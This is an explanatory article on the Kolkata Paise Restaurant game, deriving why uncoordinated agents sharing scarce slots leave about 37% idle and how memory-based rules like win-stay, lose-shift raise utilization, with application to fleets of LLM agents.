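# Do uncoordinated AI agents share limited slots efficiently? What the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem shows

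## The Kolkata Paise Restaurant game and what efficient allocation means

In the Kolkata Paise Restaurant (KPR) game, many agents choose among many scarce slots at the same time, without communicating. A slot can be a meal, a machine, a hospital bed or a booking, and it serves one agent. When two agents pick the same slot, one of them goes without, while another slot that could have served it stays empty. Physicists and economists in Kolkata introduced the game in 2007 to study this kind of waste among people. The same question now arises for software, where many AI agents may waste capacity by choosing among scarce slots without communicating.

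Many such agents are LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses the actions. The model receives a text description of its situation and returns a choice, which ordinary software carries out. In the experiments of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent runs in its own isolated session and does not see the others' reasoning. A coordinating program collects every agent's move, then computes the results and reports them to the agents. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) adds that the agents in one system often run the same underlying model, with separate contexts and no shared memory. These conditions are close to those of the KPR game, in which many similar agents choose at the same time without communicating.

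### From lunch houses to a game

Kolkata's "pice hotels" were small eateries that fed migrant workers from nearby villages in the early 1900s. Outlook Traveller's *Kolkata's Pice Hotels, Where History Meets Authentic Bengali Food* traces the name to the paisa, the lowest denomination of Indian currency. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) describes how day labourers walked to one of these places at lunchtime to save the fare. A labourer who found too many others there missed lunch, because walking to another place would have made him late for work. Each labourer therefore had one try a day, at the same hour as the others.

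The mathematics comes from the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994 about a bar in Santa Fe. In it, 100 people would like to hear music at a bar with 60 seats, and each must decide whether to go or stay at home. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) gives the payoffs: someone who goes gains if attendance is at or below the threshold and loses if it is above, and someone who stays at home gets zero. The minority game is a simplified version in which an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win.

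All three games reward anti-coordination: agents do better by choosing differently from one another. But in El Farol and the minority game, some agents must miss out however well the group coordinates. Forty of the hundred music lovers must stay at home, and in a minority game with 101 players at most 50 can win. KPR has a slot for everyone, so agents go unserved only when they fail to coordinate. An overfull bar also spoils the evening for everyone who came, whereas a crowded KPR restaurant still feeds one of its arrivals. In their review of these models, *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) stress that a KPR agent cannot stay away and that the number of places it can go grows with the number of agents.

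The first model with "Kolkata Restaurant" in its name had different rules. The physicist Bikas Chakrabarti (2007), in *Kolkata Restaurant Problem as a generalised El Farol Bar Problem*, gave each of many restaurants its own crowd threshold. After an evening above the threshold, everyone who had been there avoided the place for some time and spread out over the rest, which could push other restaurants over their own limits. He wanted to explain the size of stock market fluctuations, and the model has little to say about slots going to waste. The version that caught on is the one that he and three co-authors wrote up later and published in a physics journal in 2009. Its rules for a single round are these:

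- There are N agents and N slots, and each slot can serve one agent.
- All agents choose at the same time. Each picks one slot, without communicating, and cannot try another slot in that round.
- If several agents arrive at a slot, it serves one of them at random and the rest get nothing.
- The agents agree on a ranking. Getting the best slot is worth $u_1$ to any agent, the next best $u_2$, and so on down to $u_N$, which is still more than zero.

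If $n_k$ agents arrive at slot $k$, each has a $1/n_k$ chance of getting it, so each agent's expected payoff is $u_k/n_k$. When players repeat the game, they know what happened in earlier rounds.

According to *Development of Econophysics* (2021), a retrospective on the Kolkata research, letting each restaurant serve some larger fixed number would not fundamentally change the problem. That is right about the structure of the game, but random choice leaves a smaller share of capacity idle as slots get bigger. Polenakis and colleagues use a variant in which a slot with two or more arrivals serves nobody. Under that rule, random choice serves about 37% of a large population, against about 63% under the standard rule. The standard rule also leaves about 37% of slots empty, so a reported figure of 37% could refer to either agents served or empty slots.

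### Equilibrium with two agents and two slots

The smallest interesting case has two agents and two slots, A and B. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.8. Each cell of the table gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.8 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 0.8, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

A pure strategy names one choice, such as "pick A". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the top right cell, agent 1 has A and agent 2 has B. If agent 2 moved to A, a coin toss would decide which agent got it, and agent 2's expected payoff would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If agent 1 moved to B instead, its expected payoff would fall from 1 to 0.4. This cell is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the bottom left cell, where the agents' choices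 are swapped. The two cells in which the agents collide are not equilibria, since either agent would do better by moving to the free slot.

A mixed strategy gives each choice a probability. Suppose both agents independently pick A with probability $p$. An agent will randomize only if both slots have the same expected payoff; otherwise it would always pick the better one. If the other agent picks A with probability $p$, A is worth $1 - 0.5p$ and B is worth $0.4 + 0.4p$. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, which gives a third equilibrium, where each agent's expected payoff is also 2/3.

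This third equilibrium is inefficient. The agents collide with probability 5/9, so on average 28% of the capacity goes unused. Each agent expects 2/3, which is less than the 0.8 that the unluckier agent gets when they separate, so both would be better off if someone assigned the slots, even the agent given the worse one. The mixed equilibrium's advantage is symmetry, because both agents follow the same rule. Osborne (2004) states in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, that any symmetric game with finitely many actions has at least one symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium. He also points out that such an equilibrium can describe behaviour even if nobody randomises. If two thirds of a large population always pick A and one third always pick B, an agent who meets a random member faces the same odds.

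### Why the pure equilibria waste nothing

For the pattern in the table to hold with more agents, the worst slot must be worth more than half of the best, or $u_N > u_1/2$. Chakrabarti and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the game and prove that the pure equilibria are then exactly the outcomes in which every agent has a slot to itself.

First, suppose every agent is alone at its slot. There are as many agents as slots, so an agent that leaves its slot, worth $u_k$, must share another slot with its occupant. It would then expect at most $u_1/2$, which is less than $u_N$ and therefore less than $u_k$. Every agent would do worse by moving, so the outcome is an equilibrium.

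Now suppose some slot has two or more arrivals. Then at least one other slot is empty, because the numbers of agents and slots match. An agent at the crowded slot expects at most $u_1/2$. It would get at least $u_N$, which is more, by moving to an empty slot. So this outcome is not an equilibrium, and no pure equilibrium leaves a slot unused.

N agents can take a different slot each in N! ways (N choices for the first agent, N − 1 for the next, and so on), so the game has N! efficient equilibria. With ten agents, that is 3,628,800.

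When the half-value condition fails, a pure equilibrium can leave a slot unused. One of Osborne's exercises has the same structure as the two-agent game. Two buyers each choose between two sellers who have one unit apiece, and if both choose the same seller, one buyer gets nothing. If the more expensive seller's offer is worth less than half as much to a buyer as the cheaper one's, both buyers go to the cheaper seller and neither has a reason to switch, so one unit goes unsold. The same can happen with three slots worth 10, 6 and 3, if two agents choose the best slot and one chooses the middle. The two who share expect 5 each and would get only 3 at the empty slot, so they stay. The third also stays, because it has 6 and would expect only a third of 10 by joining them. Banerjee, Mitra and Mukherjee (2013) study this wider class of preferences in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and the Cyclically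 Fair Norm*, where it is possible for every pure equilibrium to differ from the efficient allocation. When slots differ a lot in value, then, some of the waste comes from incentives, and better information about what the others are doing would not remove it.

### Three things "efficient" can mean

The usual measure of efficiency in this literature is utilization, the fraction of slots that serve someone in a round. In the standard game, this equals the fraction of agents who get served, but only because there are as many agents as slots. With 50 agents and 100 slots, utilization cannot exceed 50% even when every agent is served.

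When slots differ in quality, the share of total value that agents obtain can differ from utilization. Suppose four slots are worth 10, 9, 8 and 6. If one stays empty, utilization is 75% regardless of which one it is, but the agents collect 82% of the available value if it is the worst slot and 70% if it is the best. Under the half-value condition, the two measures cannot differ very much, because no slot is worth twice as much as another. In the mixed equilibrium of the two-agent game, where collisions happen mostly at the better slot, utilization is 72% and the share of value is 74%.

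*Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) gives a case where the difference in quality between slots matters more. Patients who bypass their local hospital for a better-ranked one elsewhere compete with the local patients there, while beds at home go unused. An empty bed at a middling hospital lowers utilization, but the value lost depends on how much worse that hospital is, which can't be determined from a common ranking.

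The third measure is fairness over time, which the other two don't capture. All N! efficient outcomes use every slot and yield the same total value, but they differ in which agent gets which slot. If the two agents in the table repeat one of their pure equilibria for ten rounds, one collects 10 and the other 8. If they swap slots each round, both collect 9. Banerjee and colleagues call the general version of this turn-taking the cyclically fair norm, in which each agent gets each slot exactly once over N rounds. A fair outcome can also be inefficient, as in the mixed equilibrium, where both agents collect only about 6.7 over the same ten rounds.

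### Nothing in the rules assigns the slots

The proof about pure equilibria shows which outcomes are stable once the agents reach them, but not how the agents can get there. An agent in the KPR game knows the number of slots, their ranking, and that the other agents know the same things. From this it can work out that everyone should go to a different slot, but not which slot it should take.

More careful reasoning would not help either, because the agents all reason from the same facts. If they all follow the same deterministic rule, and the rule uses only what they all know, they all choose the same slot. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 slots, one agent gets served and 999 slots stay empty, which is the worst outcome the game allows. To choose different slots, the agents must differ in some way, such as by having identifying numbers that the others recognize, different histories, or separate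 coin tosses. Of these, only the coin tosses are available in the one-round game.

Because the slots are ranked, the agents' interests conflict. Each prefers the efficient equilibrium in which it gets the best slot, and only one agent can have that slot. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore argue that in repeated play, even if the agents reach an efficient outcome by luck, it breaks up in the next round as they try for better slots. This is in slight tension with their own proof that no agent gains by moving alone. The agent at the worst slot has reason to move only if it expects an agent at a better slot to move too. In a small group, repeated play and the threat of punishment can sustain such expectations, but Chakrabarti and colleagues assume a large group, where an agent cannot count on what any particular other agent will do.

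The agents must then rely on chance. If each of N agents picks one of N slots uniformly at random, the probability that they all pick different slots is N! divided by $N^N$, the number of possible outcomes. This probability is 50% for two agents, 22% for three, about 1 in 2,800 for ten, and about 1 in $10^{42}$ for a hundred. In practice, a large population that chooses at random will never reach an efficient outcome in a single round, although on average it fills about 63% of the slots.

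## Why the symmetric mixed equilibrium leaves about 37% of slots empty

If all slots are equally good and every agent picks one uniformly at random, no agent can gain by changing its own choice. Random choice is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in which all agents use the same probabilities and draw independently. This symmetric mixed equilibrium leaves about 37% of the slots empty in a large population, although the game has N! other equilibria that fill every slot. Agents who cared only about filling slots would leave just as many empty, so selfishness does not explain the loss.

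### The equilibrium when slots are equal

Let each slot be worth 1, and suppose that each of N agents picks a particular slot with probability $p$. All of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so somebody gets it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The agents are interchangeable, so each one's chance of ending up with the slot is $1/N$ of that. But an agent goes there only with probability $p$. Once it goes, its chance of getting the slot, and so its expected payoff, is

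$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{Np}.$$

This payoff falls as $p$ rises, because more rivals turn up. If the shared rule favoured one slot over another, the favoured slot would have a lower payoff, and an agent would do better by always choosing the other. So in equilibrium agents must choose every slot with the same probability, $p = 1/N$. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, show that the symmetric equilibrium is also unique when slots differ in value, as long as extra visitors never raise the payoff at a slot.

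With $p = 1/N$, a slot stays empty with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, so utilization is $1-(1-1/N)^N$.

| Agents and slots | Utilization | Empty slots on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 36.6 |
| Limit for large N | 1 − 1/e = 0.632 | 36.8% of slots |

Most of the decline happens in small groups. Ten agents already do almost as badly as a million.

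In a large population, the number of arrivals at a slot follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of slots get no visitor, 37% get exactly one, 18% get two and 8% get three or more. The slots with two or more visitors make up only 26% of the total but draw 63% of the agents, more than half of whom leave with nothing. Under the rule of Polenakis and colleagues, only agents who arrive alone get anything, so the share of agents served is also about 37%.

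When there are many agents, the share of empty slots varies little from round to round. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 slots, about 368 slots stay empty on average, and the number is within 10 of that in roughly two rounds out of three. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated a population of this size for a million rounds and found that utilization followed a bell curve centered around 63%.

In the minority game, by contrast, the loss fades as the population grows. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a symmetric equilibrium of that game in which every agent tosses a coin, and the gap between the two sides is typically around the square root of the number of agents. With 101 agents, 46 or 47 win on average out of a possible 50. With 10,001 agents, about 4,960 win out of a possible 5,000. The difference is that the minority game always has two sides, whereas KPR adds a slot for every new agent. The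 average slot still gets one visitor however large the population is, and one visitor on average is too few for the fluctuations to cancel out. (Slots with room for many agents bring some of the averaging back.)

### Unequal numbers of agents and slots

If agents in a large population choose uniformly at random and there are $L$ agents per slot, the fraction of slots in use is $1-e^{-L}$. Each slot in use serves one agent, so the fraction of agents who get a slot is $(1-e^{-L})/L$. The last column of the table compares the number of successes with the most that any allocation could achieve.

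| Agents per slot | Slots used | Agents served | Share of the achievable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 43.2% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 31.7% | 95.0% |

Equal numbers of agents and slots are the worst case. Agents seldom collide when there are many more slots than agents, and few slots stay empty when there are many more agents than slots. An operator can therefore reduce the problem by adding agents or slots, but it has to add a lot of them. Keeping 95% of slots busy takes three agents per slot, and two thirds of those agents get nothing. Giving 95% of agents a slot takes nearly ten slots per agent.

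Economists use the same calculation, usually described as throwing balls into urns at random, to explain why jobs stay vacant while people are looking for work. Each job seeker sends one application to a random vacancy, and the vacancies correspond to slots. Angelis and Bramoullé (2026), in *The Matching Function*, call this perhaps the most classic foundation for the matching function, which relates the number of hires to the numbers of job seekers and vacancies.

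They also consider the reverse case, in which everybody applies for every job and each employer independently makes an offer to one applicant at random. With $U$ applicants and $V$ vacancies, an applicant finds work with probability $1-(1-1/U)^V$, the same formula with applicants and vacancies swapped. Some applicants get several offers and others get none, and an employer whose chosen applicant goes elsewhere does not make another offer. So letting agents request every slot at once would not be enough to fill the slots. If each slot were then independently assigned to a random agent, two slots could go to the same agent, and one of them would stay empty.

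Prices do not solve the problem either when the slots are alike. In *Pricing and matching with frictions*, Burdett, Shi and Wright let sellers post prices before buyers choose where to go. In the symmetric equilibrium, similar sellers post the same price, so buyers still choose among them at random. *A Market with Frictions in the Matching Process* describes a laboratory market built on this model, in which each seller has one unit and a random draw decides who gets it when several buyers arrive. The human participants behaved broadly as the theory predicts.

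### When one slot is better than another

Uniform choice stops being an equilibrium once slots differ in value, because agents crowd towards the better ones. Take two agents and two slots, worth 1 and 0.6, and let $p$ be the probability that the other agent picks the better slot. As in the earlier example with slots worth 1 and 0.8, both slots must have the same expected payoff in equilibrium. The better slot gives $1-0.5p$ and the worse one $0.3+0.3p$. These are equal at $p = 0.875$, where each agent expects 0.5625, for a total of 1.125 out of a possible 1.6.

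They could do better with a different shared rule. If both pick the better slot with probability $p$, the expected total is

$$1-(1-p)^2 + 0.6\,(1-p^2),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.625$.

| How the two agents choose | Probability of the better slot | Utilization | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish equilibrium | 0.875 | 61% | 1.125 |
| Uniform choice | 0.5 | 75% | 1.2 |
| Best shared rule | 0.625 | 73% | 1.225 |
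| One agent at each slot | – | 100% | 1.6 |

Here selfish choices do lower the total payoff. An agent that joins another at the better slot adds nothing to the total but takes half of the other's expected payoff, so joining is worth more to the agent than to the pair. Even agents who ignored the difference in quality would collect more than agents who respond to it in their own interest. But the selfish agents lose 0.475, and the best shared rule recovers only 0.1. No rule that both agents follow independently can recover the remaining 0.375.

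In a large population, selfish choices lose less value, although they leave more slots empty. Suppose half of the slots are worth 1 and half are worth 0.6, with as many agents as slots. In equilibrium, about 1.61 agents on average choose each better slot and 0.39 choose each worse one. About 44% of slots stay empty, and the agents collect 62% of the available value. They would collect 64% if they all followed the best shared rule.

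Collet and Korman found a payment rule that closes this smaller gap completely. In their model a group gains the value of a site as soon as somebody visits it, whatever the visitors receive for themselves. If visitors who collide receive nothing, an agent's expected payoff at a slot is the slot's value times the probability that nobody else is there. On average, that is also what its visit adds to the group's total. Selfish agents then settle on the best shared rule. With N agents, this rule picks a slot worth $u_k$ with probability

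$$1-\frac{\alpha}{u_k^{1/(N-1)}},$$

where $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and slots that are not worth visiting get probability zero. For slots worth 1 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.625 and 0.375. The result depends on the contested slot still doing its work. In a restaurant, somebody would have to eat the contested meal without getting any credit for it. If a collision wastes the slot as well, as under the harsher rule of Polenakis and colleagues, two agents following the same probabilities collect only 0.75.

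### A common goal does not help

With equal slots, there isn't even a small gap to close. Suppose the agents have no interests of their own and want only to fill as many slots as possible. They still have to choose independently, and they all follow one rule, which picks slot $k$ with probability $p_k$. Expected utilization is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_k)^N\right].$$

Moving a little probability onto slot $k$ helps only when all the other agents miss that slot, which happens with probability $(1-p_k)^{N-1}$. This is higher when $p_k$ is lower, so shifting a little probability from a more likely slot to a less likely one fills more slots on average. Utilization is concave in the probabilities, which must add up to 1, so it is highest when they are all equal. For example, three agents who choose among three slots with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fill 67% of them on average,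 compared with 70% if they choose uniformly.

Selfish agents therefore already achieve the best result that the agents could reach together. The proof also covers slots of unequal value, because utilization is the share of slots filled, whatever they are worth. When all agents in a large population follow the same rule and draw independently, they fill at most about 63% of the slots, and fewer if the rule favours the better slots. Angelis and Bramoullé find a similar effect in labour markets. For a given average level of search, fewer people find jobs when some vacancies attract more applications than others or some applicants search harder.

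*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about agents with a common goal. It gives the example of two self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one that needs to get home and one that needs to get to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis go to different groups and 1 if they go to the same group. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best one is to toss a fair coin, which gives 1.5 on average. When one taxi tosses a coin, the other cannot improve this average by doing something else.

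Their theorem extends this to every game in which all players receive the same payoff. If no small change to the shared rule improves the result, then no single agent can improve it by switching to any other rule. In machine learning, developers often train one policy that all agents share. Once training reaches such an optimum, the team's payoff can rise only if at least two agents change their policies.

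The same thing happens with ten agents and ten equal slots. If all ten choose at random, they fill 6.51 slots on average. If one agent instead always goes to slot 1, the average is still 6.51, because the higher chance of filling slot 1 is exactly offset by the lower chance of filling the others. If a second agent always goes to slot 2, the average rises slightly, to 6.56. If every agent always goes to a different slot, all 10 are filled. An agent that tried specialising alone would therefore see no benefit, although the group could fill about 3.5 more slots if all ten specialised.

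But the coin-toss solution is fragile. If one taxi leans even slightly towards the people going home, the other does better by always taking the people going to work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate cases, when the best shared rule involves randomizing, nearby combinations of different rules always do better. The equilibrium calculation cannot show whether learning agents drift towards those combinations.

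### Sameness and independence

The loss requires two conditions together: the agents follow the same rule, and they draw independently. If either one fails, full utilization becomes possible.

Independent agents with different rules can fill every slot, since agent 1 can always take slot 1, agent 2 slot 2, and so on. Agents with the same rule can also fill every slot if their draws depend on one another. For example, each agent could draw a ball from an urn that contains one ball for each of the N slots, then go to the slot written on it. If the agents keep the balls, every slot gets exactly one agent. If they put each ball back before the next draw, they choose independently, and about 37% of the slots stay empty in a large population. Each agent's chance of drawing any given slot is 1/N either way.

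Drawing without putting the balls back gives a correlated equilibrium, in which agents base their choices on signals that may be related, and no agent wants to ignore its signal if it expects the others to follow theirs. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows that in almost all games, correlation can raise the players' total payoff above that of any Nash equilibrium in which three or more of them randomize. It also cites a 1986 result by Dubey that in almost all games, a Nash equilibrium can be fully efficient only if at least one player does not randomize. KPR is thus an ordinary case of a general problem, although these theorems do not give the size of the loss.

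Agents' choices also stop being independent when they arrive one after another and can react to what they find. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated a version with 1,024 agents in which each restaurant limits its queue and an agent who finds a full queue moves on to another restaurant. With room for one agent in each queue, every restaurant fills. With room for two, utilization drops to 68%, and it approaches 63% as the limit rises further. Most of the benefit comes from telling an agent straight away that a slot is taken, because an agent who joins a queue of two and then loses the draw finds out too late to try another restaurant.

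### What price-of-anarchy results prove

Computer scientists measure such losses with the price of anarchy, the total value of the best possible outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves the best possible total. Collet and Korman cite a proof that the ratio is at most 2 in games where agents who choose the same resource share its value equally. KPR is such a game in expectation, because a one-in-three chance of a meal is worth a third of a meal. Its agents therefore collect at least half of the best possible total in any equilibrium.

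For equal slots and a large population, the symmetric mixed equilibrium has a ratio of $1/0.632$, or about 1.58. The ratio can get closer to 2 when slots are very unequal. If one slot is worth 1 and 99 others are worth 0.01 each, it is an equilibrium for all 100 agents to go to the best slot, where each expects 0.01. They collect 1 out of a possible 1.99. The guarantee holds, but 99 of the 100 slots are empty. A bound on lost value is therefore not a bound on idle capacity. (Slots this unequal violate the half-value condition, so they fall outside the standard KPR game.)

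The name also suggests a cause that the ratio does not establish. The ratio compares the equilibrium with an outcome in which somebody assigns the slots, so it combines the effect of selfishness with the effect of having no assignment. Collet and Korman separate the two by comparing the equilibrium with the best rule that all agents could share. In the example with slots worth 1 and 0.6, the ordinary ratio is $1.6/1.125$, or 1.42, and theirs is $1.225/1.125$, or 1.09. With equal slots, theirs is exactly 1, so by that measure selfishness causes none of the loss, even though more than a third of the slots are empty.

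We also can't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach from a bound on the worst one. The best equilibria of KPR are fully efficient. Collet and Korman study symmetric equilibria because picking one of the many efficient ones would itself take coordination, and because agents in large systems often lack individual identities and behave alike. Emmons and colleagues expect symmetric behaviour from AI in particular, since many artificial agents will run the same source code or share learned parameters. They mention customer service chatbots and the nodes of a computing cluster as agents that may even start from identical conditions.

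### The argument applied to fleets of AI agents

Consider a fleet with as many agents as slots. The case for expecting it to waste capacity rests on five premises:

1. The agents are alike and follow one rule.
2. They draw their choices independently.
3. They ignore past rounds, so every round is like the first.
4. A slot serves one agent, and agents who lose out cannot try again in that round.
5. There is no shared signal or assignment to tell them which slot to take.

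Over a third of capacity is therefore idle on average in any fleet of six or more agents. This holds whether or not the agents are selfish or in equilibrium, because no shared rule with independent draws does better than uniform choice. Training the agents to cooperate perfectly, without changing any of the five conditions, would give the same result.

The share of empty slots can be lower or higher than 37%. Agents that remember where they succeeded may spread out and leave fewer empty, but copies of one model that tend to give the same answer may collide more often than agents choosing independently, leaving more slots empty.

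## What agents gain by remembering earlier rounds

Agents that all follow the same rule can still behave differently if the rule depends on what happened to them earlier. After one round of random choice, some agents have had a slot and others have not, and this difference can partly substitute for assigning agents to slots. But memory does not always help, and several rules that use it and sound sensible fill fewer slots than random choice does.

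For each rule in this section, all agents follow that rule in every round and, unlike learning algorithms, don't change it based on results. In the table, a winner is an agent that got a slot in the previous round, and a loser is one that did not.

| What winners do | What losers do | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Choose at random | 63% |
| Go to the best slot | Choose at random among the others | 43% |
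| Choose among better slots | Choose among slots that are no better | 50% |
| Choose among last round's empty slots | The same | 46% |
| Return once, then try for the best slot | Choose among last round's empty slots | 77% |
| Return with probability 1/(last round's crowd) | The same | 80% |
| Always return | Choose at random among all slots | 100%, slowly |
| Always return | Choose among last round's empty slots | 100%, quickly |

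The 43%, 50% and 77% come from Chakrabarti and colleagues, who simulated 1,000 agents for a million rounds in their main runs.

### How memory can make things worse

Take the rule under which winners go to the best slot. Suppose a share $f$ of the agents got a slot in the last round. They all arrive at the best slot, which serves one of them, so in a large population their contribution is practically zero. The other agents spread at random over the remaining slots. There are $1-f$ of them per slot, and they fill a share $1-e^{-(1-f)}$. If utilization is the same from one round to the next, then

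$$f = 1-e^{-(1-f)},$$

which gives $f = 0.433$. Starting from a random first round, utilization drops from 63% to 31%, goes back up to 50%, and settles near 43% after a few smaller swings. The simulated average is also about 43%.

The loss occurs because all the winners want the same slot. Sinha, Mukherjee and Chakrabarti (2020), in *Econophysics Through Computation*, review a version about taxi drivers and customers in which each driver has its own favourite customer. Winners then go after different customers, and the estimate for the same rule rises to 70%. That is probably too high, because the calculation counts customers reached by both winners and losers twice.

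The 50% utilization figure for agents who move up after a win and down after a loss is also doubtful. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that reversing the two directions would swap the shares of winners and losers without changing the problem, so the shares must be equal. This argument doesn't account for losers at the worst slot, who can't move down and must return there. Only one agent per round gets served at that slot and leaves. If 1,000 agents started out evenly spread, more than two losers would join this queue each round. A crowd would build up there, and utilization could end up below 50%.

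Avoiding yesterday's crowds sounds more promising, but it can backfire as well. Ghosh, Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009), in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem in Some Uniform Learning Strategy Limits*, had every agent choose at random among the slots that nobody had visited in the previous round. All N agents then squeeze into a share $1-f$ of the slots, so that

$$f = (1-f)\left[1-e^{-1/(1-f)}\right],$$

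and utilization is 46%. The slots that worked well yesterday all stand empty today, because the agents who had them leave too.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also tried a rule for following the crowd, in runs with 512 agents. The chance of choosing a slot is proportional to the number of agents there in the last round plus a constant $r$. They report 63% of slots filled, but only in the limit where $r$ is so large that agents almost ignore the past. In a large population, the formula implies about 58% when $r$ is 1 and 31% when $r$ is 0.1, because an empty slot tends to stay empty when $r$ is small. Their rule for avoiding the crowd replaces each probability $p$ with $1-p$ and gives 63% for any $r$. With many slots, every $p$ is tiny, so $1-p$ is almost the same for all of them and the agents choose almost uniformly.

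### Returning to a slot that worked

Utilization improves when winners return to the slots they won. In the simplest rule of this kind, a winner returns once and then competes for the best slot, while losers choose among the slots that were empty. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that this rule gives a utilization of 77%. Let $x$ be the share of agents returning in a given round. If everybody else searches the remaining slots at random, they fill 63% of those slots, and these new winners return in the next round. So $x = 0.632(1-x)$, which gives $x = 0.387$. There are as many new winners as returning agents, so together they fill 77% of the slots.

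However, this calculation assumes that agents search at random after using up their return. Under the rule, they all go to the best slot instead, where nearly all of them fail. The new winners then come only from the losers, who make up a share $1-2x$ and face equally many empty slots, so $x = 0.632(1-2x)$ and utilization is only about 56%. Sinha and colleagues recalculate utilization under the rule in a third way and get 71%. The 77% is therefore best taken as the result when agents return once and then search at random.

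A later rule does slightly better and needs less information. In the version Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2010, if $n$ agents met at a slot, each returns with probability $1/n$ and otherwise picks one of the other slots at random. An agent that was alone always returns, and on average one agent returns from any larger crowd. Agents need to know only how many others were at their own slot, and they ignore whether they were served.

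An approximate calculation shows why utilization levels off near 80%. Suppose no slot ever has more than two visitors. Because there are as many agents as slots, the share of slots with two visitors must equal the share with none. Call it $a$. Each agent in a pair leaves with probability one half, so on average one agent per pair goes looking for another slot, and together these agents fill a share $a^2$ of the slots that were empty. But both members of a pair leave a quarter of the time. This empties a share $a/4$, of which newcomers refill a fraction $a$. Gains and losses balance when

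$$a^2 = \frac{a}{4}(1-a),$$

so $a = 0.2$. A fifth of the slots are empty, a fifth have two visitors and the rest have one. Crowds of three or more do occur in the simulations, but they are rare.

Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues (2011) put utilization more precisely at 79.6% in *Phase transitions in crowd dynamics of resource allocation*, and Sinha and colleagues plot a run that averages 79%. In *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2024) found that agents reach this level in about eight rounds, whether there are 100 of them or 51,200.

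Agents can get closer to full utilization by leaving crowded slots less readily. In *Phase transition in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem*, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2020) set the probability of returning to a slot at $1/n^{\alpha}$. The rule just described has $\alpha = 1$, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes agents more likely to stay. Two agents sharing a slot then seldom both leave it, so fewer slots become empty, but the agents take longer to settle. For small $\alpha$, the share of slots left empty falls roughly as $\alpha^{0.8}$ and the settling time grows as $\alpha^{-1.18}$. Halving $\alpha$ thus cuts the share of empty slots by about 43% and makes settling take about 2.3 times as long. If $\alpha$ is zero, no agent moves, and the 37% of slots that were empty after the first round stay empty.

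Spare slots also help agents spread out. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues ran the $1/n$ rule with fewer agents than slots. When the number of agents was below about 75% of the number of slots, every agent settled into its own slot. Above that level, agents kept switching slots, although there was room for everyone. Under a second rule, each agent at a crowded slot stays with a fixed probability $p$, and the threshold is $(1+p)/2$ agents per slot.

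Waiting longer can even speed up this process. With 80 agents per 100 slots, their formula implies that small disturbances shrink to about a third of their size in 57 rounds when $p$ is 0.65, and in 24 rounds, the fastest possible, when $p$ is 0.8. Waiting can also be in an agent's own interest if it expects the others at its slot to leave.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

These crowd-avoiding rules waste capacity because an agent that gets served at a crowded slot is as likely to leave as one that doesn't. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent returns to a slot that served it and tries another after a failure. If slots are equally good, this leads to full utilization. The agent served at a slot always comes back in the next round, so a slot that has been used never becomes empty again, and the number of empty slots never rises.

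How fast the number of empty slots falls depends on whether the losers can see which slots were empty. If they can, each loser picks one of those slots at random. There are as many losers as empty slots, so the losers play a smaller KPR game among themselves and leave a fraction $1/e$ of those slots unfilled. The number of empty slots therefore falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in every round.

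If losers have to search blindly over all slots, most of them end up at a slot that already has a visitor. When a share $x$ of the slots is empty, the losers amount to $x$ agents per slot, and they all miss a given empty slot with probability $e^{-x}$. The empty share in the next round is

$$x\,e^{-x}.$$

When $x$ is small, this barely differs from $x$. The reciprocal $1/x$ goes up by slightly more than 1 per round, so after $t$ rounds the empty share is roughly $1/t$.

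The next table applies these two derivations to 1,000 agents and 1,000 slots. The values are calculated averages, not simulation results.

| Round | Empty slots if losers see the vacancies | Empty slots if losers search blindly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 135 | 255 |
| 3 | 50 | 197 |
| 4 | 18 | 162 |
| 5 | 7 | 138 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

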